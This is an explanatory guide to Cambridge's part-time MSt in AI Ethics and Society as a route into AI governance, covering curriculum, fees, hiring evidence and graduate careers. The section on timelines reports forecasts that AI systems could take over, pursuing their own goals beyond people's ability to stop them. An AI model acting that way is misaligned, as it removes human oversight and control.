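# The Cambridge MSt in AI Ethics and Society as a way into AI governance

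## How the Cambridge degree is taught, who is admitted and what it costs

The Master of Studies (MSt) in AI Ethics and Society is a part-time master's degree at Cambridge for people who already have jobs. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre that studies the effects of artificial intelligence (AI), has taught it since 2021 together with the university's department for adult education. According to the university's course page for 2027 entry, *Ethical and social thinking for the age of AI*, some students already work in the area and want a firmer intellectual grounding, while others hope to move into roles that involve more ethics or policy. Whether the degree is a good choice for those hoping to change careers depends partly on which field they want to enter.

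AI ethics is the study of what is right and fair in building and using AI, including privacy, bias and accountability. According to the University of Cambridge, William Chan, who teaches on the MSt, is also a data ethics consultant who works with legal professionals on training and events for industry. AI governance is the work of making, studying and applying rules for AI, in governments, companies, research institutes and campaign groups. A civil servant who drafts a law requiring AI developers to report serious accidents works in governance. AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, especially the most capable ones. A safety researcher might test a new model before its release to find out whether it would help a user make a biological weapon.

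AI ethics, governance and safety overlap, since a law on AI is of little use without people who can run safety tests. The Cambridge degree concentrates on ethics. Governance fills one of the four taught modules, and safety is a theme within another.

### Origins and purpose

Cambridge announced the degree as the UK's first master's in the responsible use of AI, with a first cohort due in October 2021, according to *University launches UK’s first Master’s degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence*, a report in the student newspaper Varsity. But the university set the first residential, a week of compulsory in-person teaching, for 27 September. The centre's partner was the Institute of Continuing Education, now called Professional and Continuing Education.

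Stephen Cave, then the Leverhulme Centre's executive director, said at the launch that many of AI's risks were "much more immediate than a robot revolt", and pointed to bias and injustice. In an interview the university published the same year, he hoped to attract people "making decisions right now" about the technology, from companies that develop or use AI, public bodies working on policy and regulation, and civil society. He wanted graduates to feel able to go into an organisation, assess what problems its AI systems might cause and propose ways of using them responsibly, and did not want to "churn out technology naysayers".

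The founders mainly wanted to help people do their existing jobs better. James Gazzard, the institute's director, suggested the course could also support career changes, telling Varsity that it would help adults to "re-skill and up-skill" in an emerging field.

### The course from start to finish

Cambridge lists the degree as 22 months long. Students who start in 2027 must attend four residentials: 20 to 24 September 2027, then 10 to 14 January, 24 to 28 April and 4 to 8 September 2028. Each residential accompanies one taught module and includes, by the university's estimate, about 40 hours of lectures, seminars and small-group teaching, or roughly 160 hours in total. Between residentials, students watch recorded lectures by guest speakers and join live online discussions, typically every week or fortnight on a Friday in term.

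The first module, The Nature and History of AI, starts with the technical foundations of AI and what current systems can do. It then covers how different sectors use AI and the history of the technology, including its roots in computing and administration. Students also look at how researchers define and measure intelligence in humans, animals and machines.

The second module, Ethical and Societal Challenges, has five themes: privacy, fairness and equality, safety, accountability, and human dignity and autonomy. It also covers how near-term challenges (roughly, harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased hiring) relate to long-term ones (harms that far more capable systems might cause later). Students who enrol to study AI safety will probably find most of the relevant teaching in this module.

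The third module, Governing AI, best suits someone aiming for policy work. Students compare government initiatives around the world and criticise the codes and principles that organisations have adopted. They study methods for assessing ethical impact, which means working out whom a system could harm and how, and for building ethical concerns into a design. The module also covers activism and civil society, and the University of Cambridge lists the prospects for international regulation among its topics. The first cohort took this module in its second year. Cambridge has since moved it to the first year, so the 2027 intake will reach it in April 2028, seven months into the course.

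Theories and Methods opens the second year and prepares students for the dissertation that follows. It covers a wide range for a single module, introducing the tools of philosophical ethics, the history and philosophy of science, literary and cultural studies, the social and behavioural sciences, foresight (thinking about possible futures) and critical design, in which designers make objects that question assumptions about technology.

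All MSt students do the same coursework, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Frequently Asked Questions*, whereas students on the centre's full-time MPhil, a research-minded master's, choose among seminars. MSt students can specialise only in their dissertation. The course directors find each student a supervisor during the first year. The student and supervisor agree a topic, then have five supervisions of up to an hour each, in person or online. Online workshops help with planning. For anyone hoping to move into governance or safety, the choice of topic probably matters more than any other decision in the course, because the taught modules give every graduate much the same background.

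The eight teachers whom the University of Cambridge listed for the 2025 intake lean towards the humanities and social sciences. Henry Shevlin works on the philosophy of mind, and Jonnie Penn is a historian of information technology. Jedrzej Niklas, who leads the governance module, studies how law and society shape the use of AI in public institutions. Inga Ulnicane, a political scientist by background, has written commissioned reports for the European Parliament and the European Commission. None of the biographies describes a machine-learning researcher, although Cambridge says that experts in machine learning and computer science contribute to the curriculum.

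### Assessment and workload

Students write 30,500 words for the degree. The first module requires 2,000 words and counts for 8% of the final grade. The other three require 4,500 words each and count for 14% each, and the 15,000-word dissertation counts for the remaining 50%. The first cohort wrote essays for its modules, but Cambridge now asks for the "equivalent" of those lengths and allows other formats, such as presentations, posters and projects. Examiners may also hold an oral examination on the dissertation.

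To go on to the dissertation, a student must submit all the module work and average at least 60, on a British scale where 70 usually marks first-class work. That is a hurdle for someone who last wrote an essay fifteen years ago. The short first assignment helps a little, because a poor mark on it lowers the average less than a poor mark later. Cambridge gives some guidance on academic writing and assigns each student an academic adviser, who holds one group session and one individual session for each assessment. Beyond that, it expects students to improve their writing on their own.

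Students do most of the work outside the classroom. The degree carries 180 credits, and British universities conventionally count ten hours of study per credit. That makes 1,800 hours, or close to 20 hours a week over the whole course. The figure is nominal, and fast readers will need less time, but it reflects the workload better than the timetable of residentials and Fridays.

### Who gets in

Applicants normally need a 2.1, the second-highest class of British honours degree, or its equivalent from abroad. People without one can apply with relevant professional experience or other higher-level study. Everyone has to show a "demonstrable commitment" to the ethical use of AI, so a complete newcomer would do well to build some evidence of this before applying. Cambridge also requires a high standard of English. Applicants with another first language who take IELTS, one of the tests it accepts,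 need 7.5 overall and at least 7.0 in each part.

The application itself involves a fair amount of writing:

- a personal statement of 500 to 600 words
- a writing sample of up to 5,000 words on any topic
- a research proposal of up to 500 words for a possible dissertation

The writing sample can be non-academic, such as a news article, an internal report or a blog post, which helps people whose best writing has been for an employer. Selectors use the proposal for shortlisting and discuss it at interview, but students do not have to stick to it later. Applicants also send a CV, transcripts and the names of two referees. Cambridge prefers academic referees but accepts employers for applicants who left university long ago.

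Cambridge plans for about 65 students a year and receives on average four applications for each place. The chance of an offer may be somewhat better than one in four, since some people turn offers down. For 2027 entry, applications opened on 9 September 2026 and close on 25 February 2027. Online interviews for shortlisted candidates begin in mid-March, and Cambridge sends conditional offers from May. The previous intake had two rounds, and Cambridge urged people to apply in the first, while places remained. Selectors now consider all applications together after a single deadline, so applying early has no obvious advantage.

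Cambridge says there is no typical student. Many applicants work for technology companies, and others come from the public sector, finance, education and health. *Master of Studies*, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's description of the degree, gives three examples of people the course is meant for: someone who makes technology and wants it to do no harm, a consultant who must advise on "responsible" strategy, and a leader who buys technology for a community. All three can use what they learn at work. The description also addresses people "looking for a new direction", but in less detail.

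Students from overseas attend the residentials as visitors and go home in between. This lets people who cannot move to Britain take the degree. It also means that enrolling does not give overseas students the right to work in Britain, including in AI policy.

### Fees, other costs and funding

The first cohort's fee was £20,000 for home students and £30,000 for overseas students. For the 2025 intake, the University of Cambridge set the fees at £24,894 for home students and £37,332 for overseas students. These fees cover the whole course.

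Figures for later intakes are confusing because course-listing sites present them as annual. University Compare's *AI Ethics and Society MSt* gives £26,136 and £39,198 for the 2026 intake and labels both "Year 1". Mastersportal's *AI Ethics and Society* lists the same two sums as fees "per year" but elsewhere gives annual fees of £14,256 and £21,380. If £26,136 were the fee for one year, a home student would pay over £52,000 for the degree, more than double what the previous intake paid.

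The figures of £26,136 and £39,198 appear to be mislabelled totals for 2026. Each is 5% above the official total for 2025, consistent with an ordinary yearly rise. Doubling Mastersportal's lower figures gives £28,512 and £42,760, which are 9% above the 2026 totals and are probably the totals for 2027.

| Intake | Home, whole course | Overseas, whole course | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £20,000 | £30,000 | Official: University of Cambridge |
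| 2025 | £24,894 | £37,332 | Official: University of Cambridge |
| 2026 | £26,136 | £39,198 | University Compare, read as a total |
| 2027 (probable) | £28,512 | £42,760 | Mastersportal, annual figures doubled |

Prices for other part-time Cambridge degrees support this reading. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Fees and funding* lists a two-year total of £44,400 for the MSt in Entrepreneurship starting in 2027. The University of Cambridge's *Fees and Funding* lists two-year totals of £22,638 and £39,900 for the MSt in International Relations. A home fee of £28,512 falls within this range, whereas £52,000 would exceed all three. But the 2027 figure for the AI ethics degree comes from a single listing site, so applicants should confirm the official total under "Course details" on Cambridge's course page before budgeting.

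Applying costs £85, unless the applicant qualifies for a waiver. Students also pay for their own travel, lodging and food during the residentials. Lodging for four residential weeks of five nights each would add £2,000 at an assumed £100 a night, so a home student starting in 2027 will probably spend more than £30,000 in total. Someone who flies in from another continent four times will spend much more.

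Students also need time away from work. The residentials take up 20 working days, all within the twelve months from September 2027 to September 2028. For many employees without study leave, that would use most of a year's holiday. The Friday sessions may also need an employer's consent.

Employers can pay some or all of the fee. The University of Cambridge's *Funding a part-time Master's at Cambridge* (2025) advises students to make a case for how the course will benefit their team, and to ask for study leave if the employer doesn't offer money. That case is easier to make for a manager who will use the learning in their current job than for someone who is studying in order to leave. The student remains liable for the fee even when an employer has agreed to pay it, according to the University of Cambridge's *About external funding*.

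Bursaries are scarce, and the only one in the funding guide is for Black British Caribbean writers on two writing degrees. The University of Cambridge's *New bursaries and expanded support to help more learners access Cambridge study* (2026) covers undergraduate courses and courses that lead to no qualification, and the discounts for teachers and people on state benefits in its *Concessions information* apply to online and weekend courses. Mastersportal lists awards of £13,760 for Real Estate and £34,680 for Sustainability Leadership, two other part-time master's degrees at Cambridge, but none specifically for AI Ethics and Society. It also lists the Harry Desai Fund, a need-based award for UK master's students, but applicants would have to check whether part-time students are eligible.

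Most people without a sponsor therefore have to borrow or use savings. For courses starting on or after 1 August 2026, students who normally live in England may qualify for a government master's loan of up to £13,206, about half the apparent home fee for that year's intake. Oxford Brookes University tells its applicants that part-time students receive the money over two years. The Institute of Continuing Education reported 120 students with such loans across all its MSt degrees in its *Annual Report* for 2023–24. Cambridge also lets students pay in instalments. Current and former members of the British armed forces may be able to use the Ministry of Defence's learning credits.

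## Arguments for and against a master's degree as a way into AI governance

A student who spends nearly £30,000 and a nominal 1,800 hours on the Cambridge degree can hope to benefit in three ways. The degree is useful as a signal if employers infer something good about its holder, such as persistence or a serious interest in AI, whatever the student learned. It provides a network if classmates and teachers later pass on news of jobs or vouch for the graduate. And students may learn things that make them better at the work. A person can get one of these benefits without the others. For example, someone who read the whole syllabus at home would learn a good deal but have nothing to put on a CV, and a student who did little work could still make useful contacts.

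The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence promises all three in its description of the MSt, which offers "trusted and globally-recognised expertise" and an international network of peers, experts and "world leaders in AI and AI Ethics". Universities write such pages to attract applicants, so the better arguments for a master's come from people who don't recruit for one.

### Credentials, contacts and senior posts

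The fullest argument is in *US policy master's degrees*, a guide from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours. It draws on background reading, the experience of people who work in Washington and conversations with more than two dozen policy professionals. The charity concludes that a master's is useful and often necessary for policy jobs, more so in think tanks and federal agencies than in congressional offices. Junior posts are less likely to require a master's, but applicants without one compete against people who have one.

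Lacking a degree matters more later in a career. According to 80,000 Hours, people without one may find it hard to reach senior posts, where they would have the most influence, or to move between Congress, agencies and think tanks. The charity regards this as degree inflation and probably bad for society, but it still affects individual applicants.

Another argument for a master's degree is that it provides contacts and knowledge. Employers fill many policy jobs through people they trust, without advertising the jobs. Students also learn policy vocabulary and how institutions work, and they build expertise in a subject before a busy job leaves no time for it. People who study alone often can't tell which parts of a subject are important.

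Two further points in the guide suit the Cambridge format. 80,000 Hours calls the chance to hold a job while studying "especially important and underappreciated". It also advises most new graduates to work for one to three years before a master's, but thinks a policy degree may be the only way for people further into another career to move into policy immediately.

### How far the Washington advice applies to Cambridge

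The argument about prestige applies well to the MSt. 80,000 Hours says employers pay much more attention to the name of the university than to the title of the degree, which helps a course as unfamiliar as this one. The guide also quotes Chris Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago, who thinks an elite university most helps ambitious people who have little experience, are new to public or non-profit work, or want to change career or country. He thinks it matters much less for people with a long record in those sectors. An engineer leaving a software company would therefore gain more from Cambridge's name than a civil servant with fifteen years in a ministry.

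Other parts of the advice fit less well, because 80,000 Hours has a different kind of course in mind.

| | Courses that 80,000 Hours favours | Cambridge MSt |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Washington, close to most federal policy jobs | Cambridge for four weeks, otherwise online |
| Teachers | Mostly people with policy jobs who teach part-time | Mostly academics |
| Writing | Policy memos and short research papers | Essays or equivalent projects, and a long dissertation |
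| Choice | Few compulsory classes, many relevant options | The same taught modules for everyone |
| Subject | General policy, with room to specialise | AI ethics and society throughout |

A student in Washington can take a policy job or internship during the degree, and 80,000 Hours values part-time study mainly for that reason. The MSt lets students keep the job they already have, which may not involve policy. An accountant who stays in the same job for the 22 months keeps a salary but gains no policy experience, while a civil servant who moves to a technology team halfway through gets both.

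The charity also prefers general degrees to specialised ones, because changing fields later is harder for a specialist. It would recommend a narrow degree only to someone very sure of their field. The Cambridge course is cheaper than the leading American ones, which charge about $31,000 to $66,000 a year before financial aid.

The guide has little on how British or European employers treat a master's. But it does suggest looking up the education of people in the senior jobs one admires, which is quick and works anywhere.

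### What people who hire look for

Miles Brundage (2024), who managed a policy team at OpenAI when he wrote his careers advice, was more sceptical. He treated degrees as signals of "grit and skill", and assumed that graduates in many disciplines could write reasonably well. But no formal credential would assure him that a candidate would add value. He relied on interviews to judge qualities that a CV doesn't capture well, such as attitudes to collaboration, and gave a lot of weight to candidates' past writing.

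Brundage also had the impression, which he called anecdotal, that the field had too few senior researchers who could work independently and mentor others, and too many junior applicants for each post. If he was right, a degree that makes someone a slightly better junior candidate helps them where competition for jobs is strongest.

More recent evidence from employers supports the same conclusion. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) summarises answers from 38 leaders of organisations concerned with the safe development of advanced AI. When asked how newcomers should build their skills, they repeatedly named short courses and fellowships, and no master's degree was among the programmes mentioned more than once. Several thought that a course or fellowship could teach talented people, or those with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI for posts outside technical research.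 For policy posts, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty.

MATS Research, which runs training programmes in AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They put the most trust in having worked with the candidate themselves, or in hearing from a respected colleague who had, and less in credentials, interviews or even publications. Senior staff have little time to supervise, so a bad appointment is a serious problem. Ordinary academic references helped little because, in the words of one comment, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

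The finding about references matters for the MSt because a dissertation supervisor who is well known in AI safety or governance could write the kind of reference these employers trust. But a supervisor can't learn much about a student from a few short supervisions, and the course directors may not match a student with such a supervisor. To get such a reference, a student would probably have to do more work with the supervisor, such as turning the dissertation into a joint paper.

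Some of this evidence may deserve less weight because MATS Research and BlueDot both have an interest in alternatives to a degree. MATS Research benefits if employers value its programmes, and only a few of its interviews concerned governance. BlueDot provides short courses, and its *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports demand for people with a strong record, built over years of work or through "a few impressive projects". However, both accounts agree with that of Brundage, who was hiring for a company.

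The sceptical evidence also comes largely from employers in AI safety, whereas the case for credentials rests mainly on federal agencies and think tanks. Each view may be right for those employers. Someone applying to a small safety charity probably needs work to show, and someone applying to an established think tank may need the degree as well. Routes into governance are less developed than routes into technical research, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. A degree can therefore help more in governance than in technical research.

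Many MSt students are well into their careers rather than part of the glut of junior applicants, but experience elsewhere doesn't transfer automatically. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people from law, technology, policy, consulting and similar fields, with 15 years' experience on average, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. A master's could help such people explain the change to an employer. It is less likely to give them direct experience of government, which MATS Research found most lacking in governance candidates. The interviewees thought people learn how agencies and legislatures really operate by working in or alongside them, and that reading can't replace this.

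### Coursework as written output

If employers want writing, a degree that requires 30,500 words of it should help. The MSt gives students deadlines, feedback and a supervisor, and many people with full-time jobs would write far less without them. This is a good reply to Brundage, but only if people other than the two examiners read the work, because otherwise it does nothing for the student's reputation.

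The leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed strongly advised applicants to make their work public, so that employers can see they are capable and take initiative. Brundage warned against putting all one's effort into formal papers. Shorter pieces bring feedback sooner and are easier to time, and he found many policy papers of little use because they came too early or too late. A 15,000-word dissertation, finished almost two years after the course begins, is among the slower forms of writing.

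Students can avoid much of this by planning for publication from the start. For example, if a government consults on whether AI developers should have to report accidents, a student who has written a 4,500-word essay on that question could cut it to three pages, submit it and post it online. Christopher Parsons, a technology policy specialist who joined Ontario's privacy regulator, recommended this kind of submission in April 2026 because few individuals write to parliamentary committees and the people who follow an issue will notice the submitter's name.

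Parsons's own career supports both sides. Because of almost 20 years of blogging, employers and academic supervisors often knew Parsons's work before they met Parsons. But Parsons also credits graduate study, especially courses on how policy gets made, and training in philosophy, which helps in arguing for privacy and security from first principles. Parsons thinks a student's great advantage is time to read and write, but part-time students with demanding jobs have much less of it.

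The case for a degree is stronger for research posts. In *AI policy and strategy research*, 80,000 Hours calls research experience the most important qualification for such work and counts university coursework towards it. Some research posts require a master's or a doctorate, and an advanced degree can help with others, though the charity warns that getting one takes a lot of time. The MSt dissertation would be more useful to someone who has never done a long piece of research than to someone who already writes reports for a regulator.

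### Earnings and job advertisements

Larger studies can help test these opinions, though neither of the two most relevant ones covers a degree quite like this. *The earnings returns to postgraduate degrees in the UK* (Britton, Buscha and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, used tax and university records for about a million graduates. At age 35, men and women with a master's earned roughly 7% more than people with only a first degree. Much of that gap was a selection effect, meaning that it came from differences in who takes a master's. Once the researchers allowed for background and for the subject, class and university of the first degree, women with a master's earned about 2% more and men about 2% less.

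The effect on earnings varied widely by subject. Among women, a master's in law, economics or management raised earnings by around 20%, while one in philosophy lowered them by more than 10%. People with a first degree in a low-paying subject usually gained from a master's in a different field. Those who had studied a well-paid subject, such as law or economics, tended to do best by staying in it.

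The study left out part-time degrees and anyone who finished a master's after 30, so it excludes most of the people Cambridge designed the MSt for. Earnings are also a poor measure of success for someone who would take a pay cut to work on AI policy. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a master's pays for itself.

*Skills or Degree?* (Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, 2023, revised 2024) analysed about 11 million British job advertisements from January 2018 to June 2024. It counted a job as an AI role if the advertisement mentioned at least one of 157 AI skills. Among the advertisements that gave a salary, those asking for an AI skill offered 23% more than otherwise similar jobs. The premium was 13% for a master's and 33% for a doctorate. The share of AI roles with a formal education requirement fell from 36% in 2018 to about 31% in 2023.

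The study seems to support Brundage's doubts about credentials, but it applies poorly to governance. The AI skills it covers are technical ones such as machine learning, which the MSt doesn't train people to practise. AI roles also remained much more likely than other jobs to require formal education (about 33% against 12% over the whole period).

The economic explanation could even favour getting a degree. Bone and colleagues argue that employers relax degree requirements when they can't find enough skilled people, and cite earlier research showing that employers add them when applicants are plentiful. If junior governance posts attract far too many candidates, as Brundage believed, employers there have a reason to keep using degrees to screen applicants.

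### Whether there is time

A student who starts in September 2027 will finish in the summer of 2029, which some people in AI safety think is too long to wait. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, began a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives his definition of a takeover: AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, and people can no longer stop them.

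Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that Christiano saw "meaningful risks" even within six to twelve months. In a podcast published the following week, he put the risk of AI takeover over the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and higher if developers race ahead without precautions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen.

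Christiano's three years end in November 2029, a few months after the 2027 intake finishes. If he is right, some of the most important decisions about AI will be made while these students are still on the course. The best argument for a credential, that it can lead to senior posts, would also be much weaker, because few graduates would have time to reach them.

Other forecasters expect much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The median date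 for superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, was 2047. On those median dates, someone who graduates in 2029 could have about two decades to use the degree.

The panel estimated when AI would reach a certain level of ability, while Christiano estimated when a loss of control would occur, so their dates aren't directly comparable. But they do disagree, since Constantin also reports that Christiano saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down.

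The panel may have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would reliably complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours by 8 May, before the survey closed. Christiano also cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. This evidence makes 2050 look late, but it is far from enough to establish his three-year warning.

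80,000 Hours considers urgency a reason against any graduate degree, but rarely a decisive one for someone who wants to work in AI policy and would otherwise take a policy master's. That seems right for a part-time course, if students don't wait until graduation to apply for jobs. Anyone offered a good policy job in 2027 should probably take it, whether or not they also enrol. By the summer of 2029 they would have nearly two years' experience, which is within the range that employers told 80,000 Hours was plenty.

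Someone without an offer can compare the degree with other ways to spend the same evenings. The nominal 1,800 hours amount to about 48 full-time weeks, enough to write and publish a good deal without a university, though not everyone would keep going past the first two weeks. 80,000 Hours suggests writing analyses of AI policy and asking people in the field for comments. It adds that if a month or so of this brings little progress or encouragement, a fellowship or graduate programme may be a better place to learn. Applicants for 2027 entry still have time to try this before applications close.

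## What graduates have gone on to do

Cambridge doesn't appear to have published figures on what MSt graduates did next. The public evidence consists of profiles, interviews and CVs for a handful of people, and universities chose many of these to advertise their courses.

### Destination figures

Cambridge probably holds some data on what MSt graduates do next. The national Graduate Outcomes survey covers everyone who completes a course, according to the University of Cambridge's *After graduation*, so MSt students receive it about 15 months after they finish. The University of Cambridge's *View Cambridge Graduate Outcomes* offers detailed summaries to current staff and students, but not to applicants. The public results, described in HESA's *88% of 2022/23 graduates in work or further study*, include breakdowns by university and by subject, which are too broad to show outcomes for one small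 degree.

Even figures for the MSt alone would be based on very few responses. *Teaching AI Governance Expertise* (Niklas, 2025) puts the intake at 40 to 60 students a year. Only 32% of graduates gave a complete response to the latest survey, according to Wonkhe's *Graduate Outcomes 2023-24*. At that rate, an MSt cohort would give 13 to 19 responses, so two or three career changes would shift the percentages a lot.

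Prospects Luminate's *What do Masters graduates do?* (2018) examined 41,230 UK residents six months after they finished a master's in 2016. Those who had studied part-time had better employment outcomes than those who had studied full-time, and they often returned to their existing employer in professional or management posts. Much of their advantage is probably a selection effect, because people who study part-time usually have a job before they start.

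### MSt students who stayed in their field

The course's founders designed it mainly for people in work, so staying in the same job isn't a failure. Dominic, who works for the bank NatWest Group, kept his full-time job throughout. In the University of Cambridge's *Dominic*, he says he sent all his essays to senior colleagues and often changed their views, for instance on shareholder voting in large technology companies. His coursework therefore had readers who could act on it. He also ran a panel on gender and AI with one of the professors, which more than 200 employees attended. He doesn't mention a new post or any change in the bank's policies, and how far he influenced his colleagues is his own estimate.

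Giulia Trojano joined the law firm Withers in 2017 and took the MSt from 2023 to 2025. Shortly after she finished, *106. Companion AI with Giulia Trojano* (Byford and Trojano, 2025) described her as a competition lawyer who works on environmental claims and on cases against large technology companies for abusing their market power. She also writes for journals about technology, politics and society. Her interest in the subject predated the degree, as she took short courses in AI law and data law in 2022.

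Oumaima Hajri, a member of the first cohort, also worked in the field when she enrolled. She had a postgraduate degree in data science and was researching responsible AI at Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences, where she helped Dutch media organisations adopt AI. In an interview for AIhub's *New voices in AI* (2022), she complained that her data science course had covered ethics in two short classes and a discussion of the trolley problem. She hoped to work in politics eventually, perhaps after a doctorate.

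Hajri's biography from CPDP, a conference on privacy and data protection, apparently dates from after that interview. In it, she is now a lecturer as well as a researcher at the same university, and she leads an alliance that wants a moratorium on military AI. Such campaigning is governance work, and she took it up without changing employer.

### Research, consultancy and policy

Alva Markelius took the MSt between a first degree in cognitive science and a doctorate in computer science at Cambridge. Her *Curriculum Vitae* also lists robotics research in Seoul and Paris before the MSt and a research engineering job in Gothenburg during it. Her doctorate continues her work on robots. In Women in AI Ethics' *#IamthefutureofAI*, she traces her interest in ethics to a project in Korea on bias in facial recognition. The MSt probably added ethical training to a research career that had already begun.

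The degree brought Markelius into contact with the Leverhulme Centre, where she worked for a year as a research assistant on a project to measure the cognitive abilities of AI systems. In *Alva J.K. Markelius*, she says that she and several members of her MSt cohort founded EthicAI, a firm that advises organisations on the risks of their AI systems. The firm has since launched an online platform for AI assurance, according to Scientific Computing World's *EthicAI Advisory*. AI assurance means checking whether a system meets standards such as safety and fairness.

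EthicAI is the best public evidence that the MSt's network leads to work, but its founders weren't beginners. EthicAI promotes their earlier leadership experience at other organisations.

Mateus Bolson Ruzzarin also went into consulting, before graduating. Ruzzarin ran a continuing education business and, according to Advertising Week's *Mateus Bolson Ruzzarin*, branched out into AI consulting because of the MSt. Few other students link a change in their work so directly to the course. Self-employed people may find the degree useful sooner than employees do, because they can offer clients a new service without waiting for a vacancy.

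Siobhan may be changing fields, though so far the move is a plan rather than a job. She previously worked in the energy sector and did postgraduate study in neuroscience and psychology. According to the University of Cambridge's *Siobhan*, she is preparing for further research on AI and children's rights, and wants to contribute to governance frameworks that take children's own choices seriously.

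Jenifer Cheung's career comes closest to a move into policy. She was a research assistant in science and technology at RAND, a policy research institute, and then became technology ethicist at Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, where her work includes advising start-ups, investors and government. But AI Data Analytics Network's *Jenifer Cheung* gives no dates for her Cambridge degree, so it could have come before, between or after these two jobs.

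None of these seven records shows a move into a government department, an AI safety institute or a company that builds frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Some graduates may well have done so without publicity. Four cohorts should have finished by now, or about 160 to 240 people, based on the intake Niklas gave and if nearly everyone completed the course. Civil servants also have less reason than consultants to advertise themselves online.

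### Graduates of the full-time MPhil

At least two graduates of the MPhil at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence have gone to work for the British government's institute for testing advanced AI. Jai Patel, who studied in 2023–24, joined when it was still the AI Safety Institute. In the Centre's *MPhil in Ethics of AI, Data & Algorithms*, Patel attributes getting the job to the people met through the course and "the signal of the master's programme".

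Patel's account supports two of the main arguments for a degree, its network and its value as a signal. The account would be stronger evidence if it came from the institute, because successful applicants can rarely tell which part of their application persuaded the employer.

Elizabeth Dearden-Williams is an AI risk adviser at the same body, now called the AI Security Institute. Her biography appears in The Algorithmic Majorities Project's *Meet Our Team* with those of five other MPhil graduates. This is a less selective group than a university would put in an advertisement:

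- Suvradip Maitra, formerly a privacy and technology lawyer, is studying for a doctorate in Australia.
- Mathilda Mulert is studying for a doctorate at Oxford.
- María Hernández Jurado spent seven years in research and consultancy on gender equality, and is now a researcher and consultant on technology and inequality.
- Louie Lang, a philosophy graduate, does research on AI ethics and is affiliated with a non-profit organisation.
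- Isabel Kraus Koval teaches mathematics at a high school in Washington, and also writes and does research.

One of the six works in government, and two went on to doctorates. The six aren't a random sample, since people who join a project with former classmates are probably more likely than other graduates to have stayed interested in AI. The course seems to have affected Mulert's choice of career. She told the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence that the freedom to develop her own ideas made her realise she wanted a doctorate. She began it in September 2025 and is building on her MPhil research, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Mathilda Mulert*.

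These results may not carry over to the MSt, even though the same centre teaches both degrees. The MPhil takes nine months of full-time study, after which most students have to find something new to do, so almost every graduate's biography will include a move. MSt students who have kept their jobs don't have to move when the course ends. Some MPhil students also have little work experience. Dearden-Williams lists a first degree in politics and international relations and no earlier job, so her post at the institute may have been the start of her career, which is a different position from that of a 45-year-old engineer with a mortgage.

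### Graduates of other universities

Tracy Woods is closer to a typical MSt student. She was head of AI and analytics consulting for Europe at Cognizant, a large technology services company, when she began a part-time master's in philosophy and AI at Northeastern University London. She graduated in 2023 and stayed with the company. According to *Tech sector examines the risks and rewards of AI* in Northeastern Global News, she called the first meetings of what became Cognizant's AI responsibility council, then left legal and compliance staff to run it. She also persuaded the head of the British business to fund a series of public workshops on AI.

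Woods had done much the same thing before, taking a qualification in information privacy ahead of the European Union's 2018 data protection rules. Cognizant later set up a department for that work. With her seniority and habits, she might have started an AI council without a master's, though she says she wanted to understand AI's social effects and that Cognizant's many in-house courses were not what she was looking for.

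Tess Buckley took the same degree after moving from Canada, already intending to become an AI ethicist. She graduated in 2022 and worked for a data analysis start-up. In January 2024 she joined techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, to manage its work on digital ethics and AI safety. Hers is the clearest case outside the MPhil of someone reaching a governance job after a master's.

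Alayna Kennedy began moving towards AI governance while a data scientist at IBM, working closely with the company's ethics board. Kennedy then left for a master's in science and technology in society at the University of Edinburgh, finished in 2022, and is now a manager of AI governance at Mastercard. In the university's *Alayna Kennedy*, Kennedy calls the degree a "huge pivot point".

Part of the benefit came from writing the dissertation with Data & Society, an American research institute that studies the social effects of technology. Kennedy says that Edinburgh's name helped in gaining access to such organisations. An MSt student could try to arrange something similar and ask the partner organisation for a reference.

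Eloïse Gabadou, another Edinburgh graduate, also used a dissertation to reach people outside the university. Gabadou had worked for four years in civic technology, which uses digital tools to involve citizens in public decisions, and had worked with the European Commission and the OECD. The dissertation centred on a two-day assembly that drew up principles for the use of generative AI at the Edinburgh Futures Institute. Gabadou presented the results at a symposium during the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to the institute's *Alumni Spotlight*, and now works independently on projects including community-led audits of AI systems.

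### Whether they needed the degree

Few graduates say what they would have done without their degree. One exception is a graduate who took a master's in public policy at King's College London, wrote a dissertation on AI policy and then joined the civil service. This graduate could have joined without the master's, but probably started one pay grade higher because the course gave them experience and enough free time to apply for several jobs instead of accepting the first offer.

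The King's graduate was still glad to have taken the degree because it taught research methods that would have been hard to learn alone. But the graduate found out only later that the civil service sometimes pays for employees to take a master's when there is a reasonable business case. Anyone who would be happy in a general civil service post could therefore apply for one first and then ask about funding.

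For most of the others, a selection effect is hard to rule out. Kennedy was doing governance work before the master's, and Hajri was already a researcher in responsible AI. Cambridge also admits only people who can show a commitment to the ethical use of AI, so many of them would presumably have acted on it without the degree.

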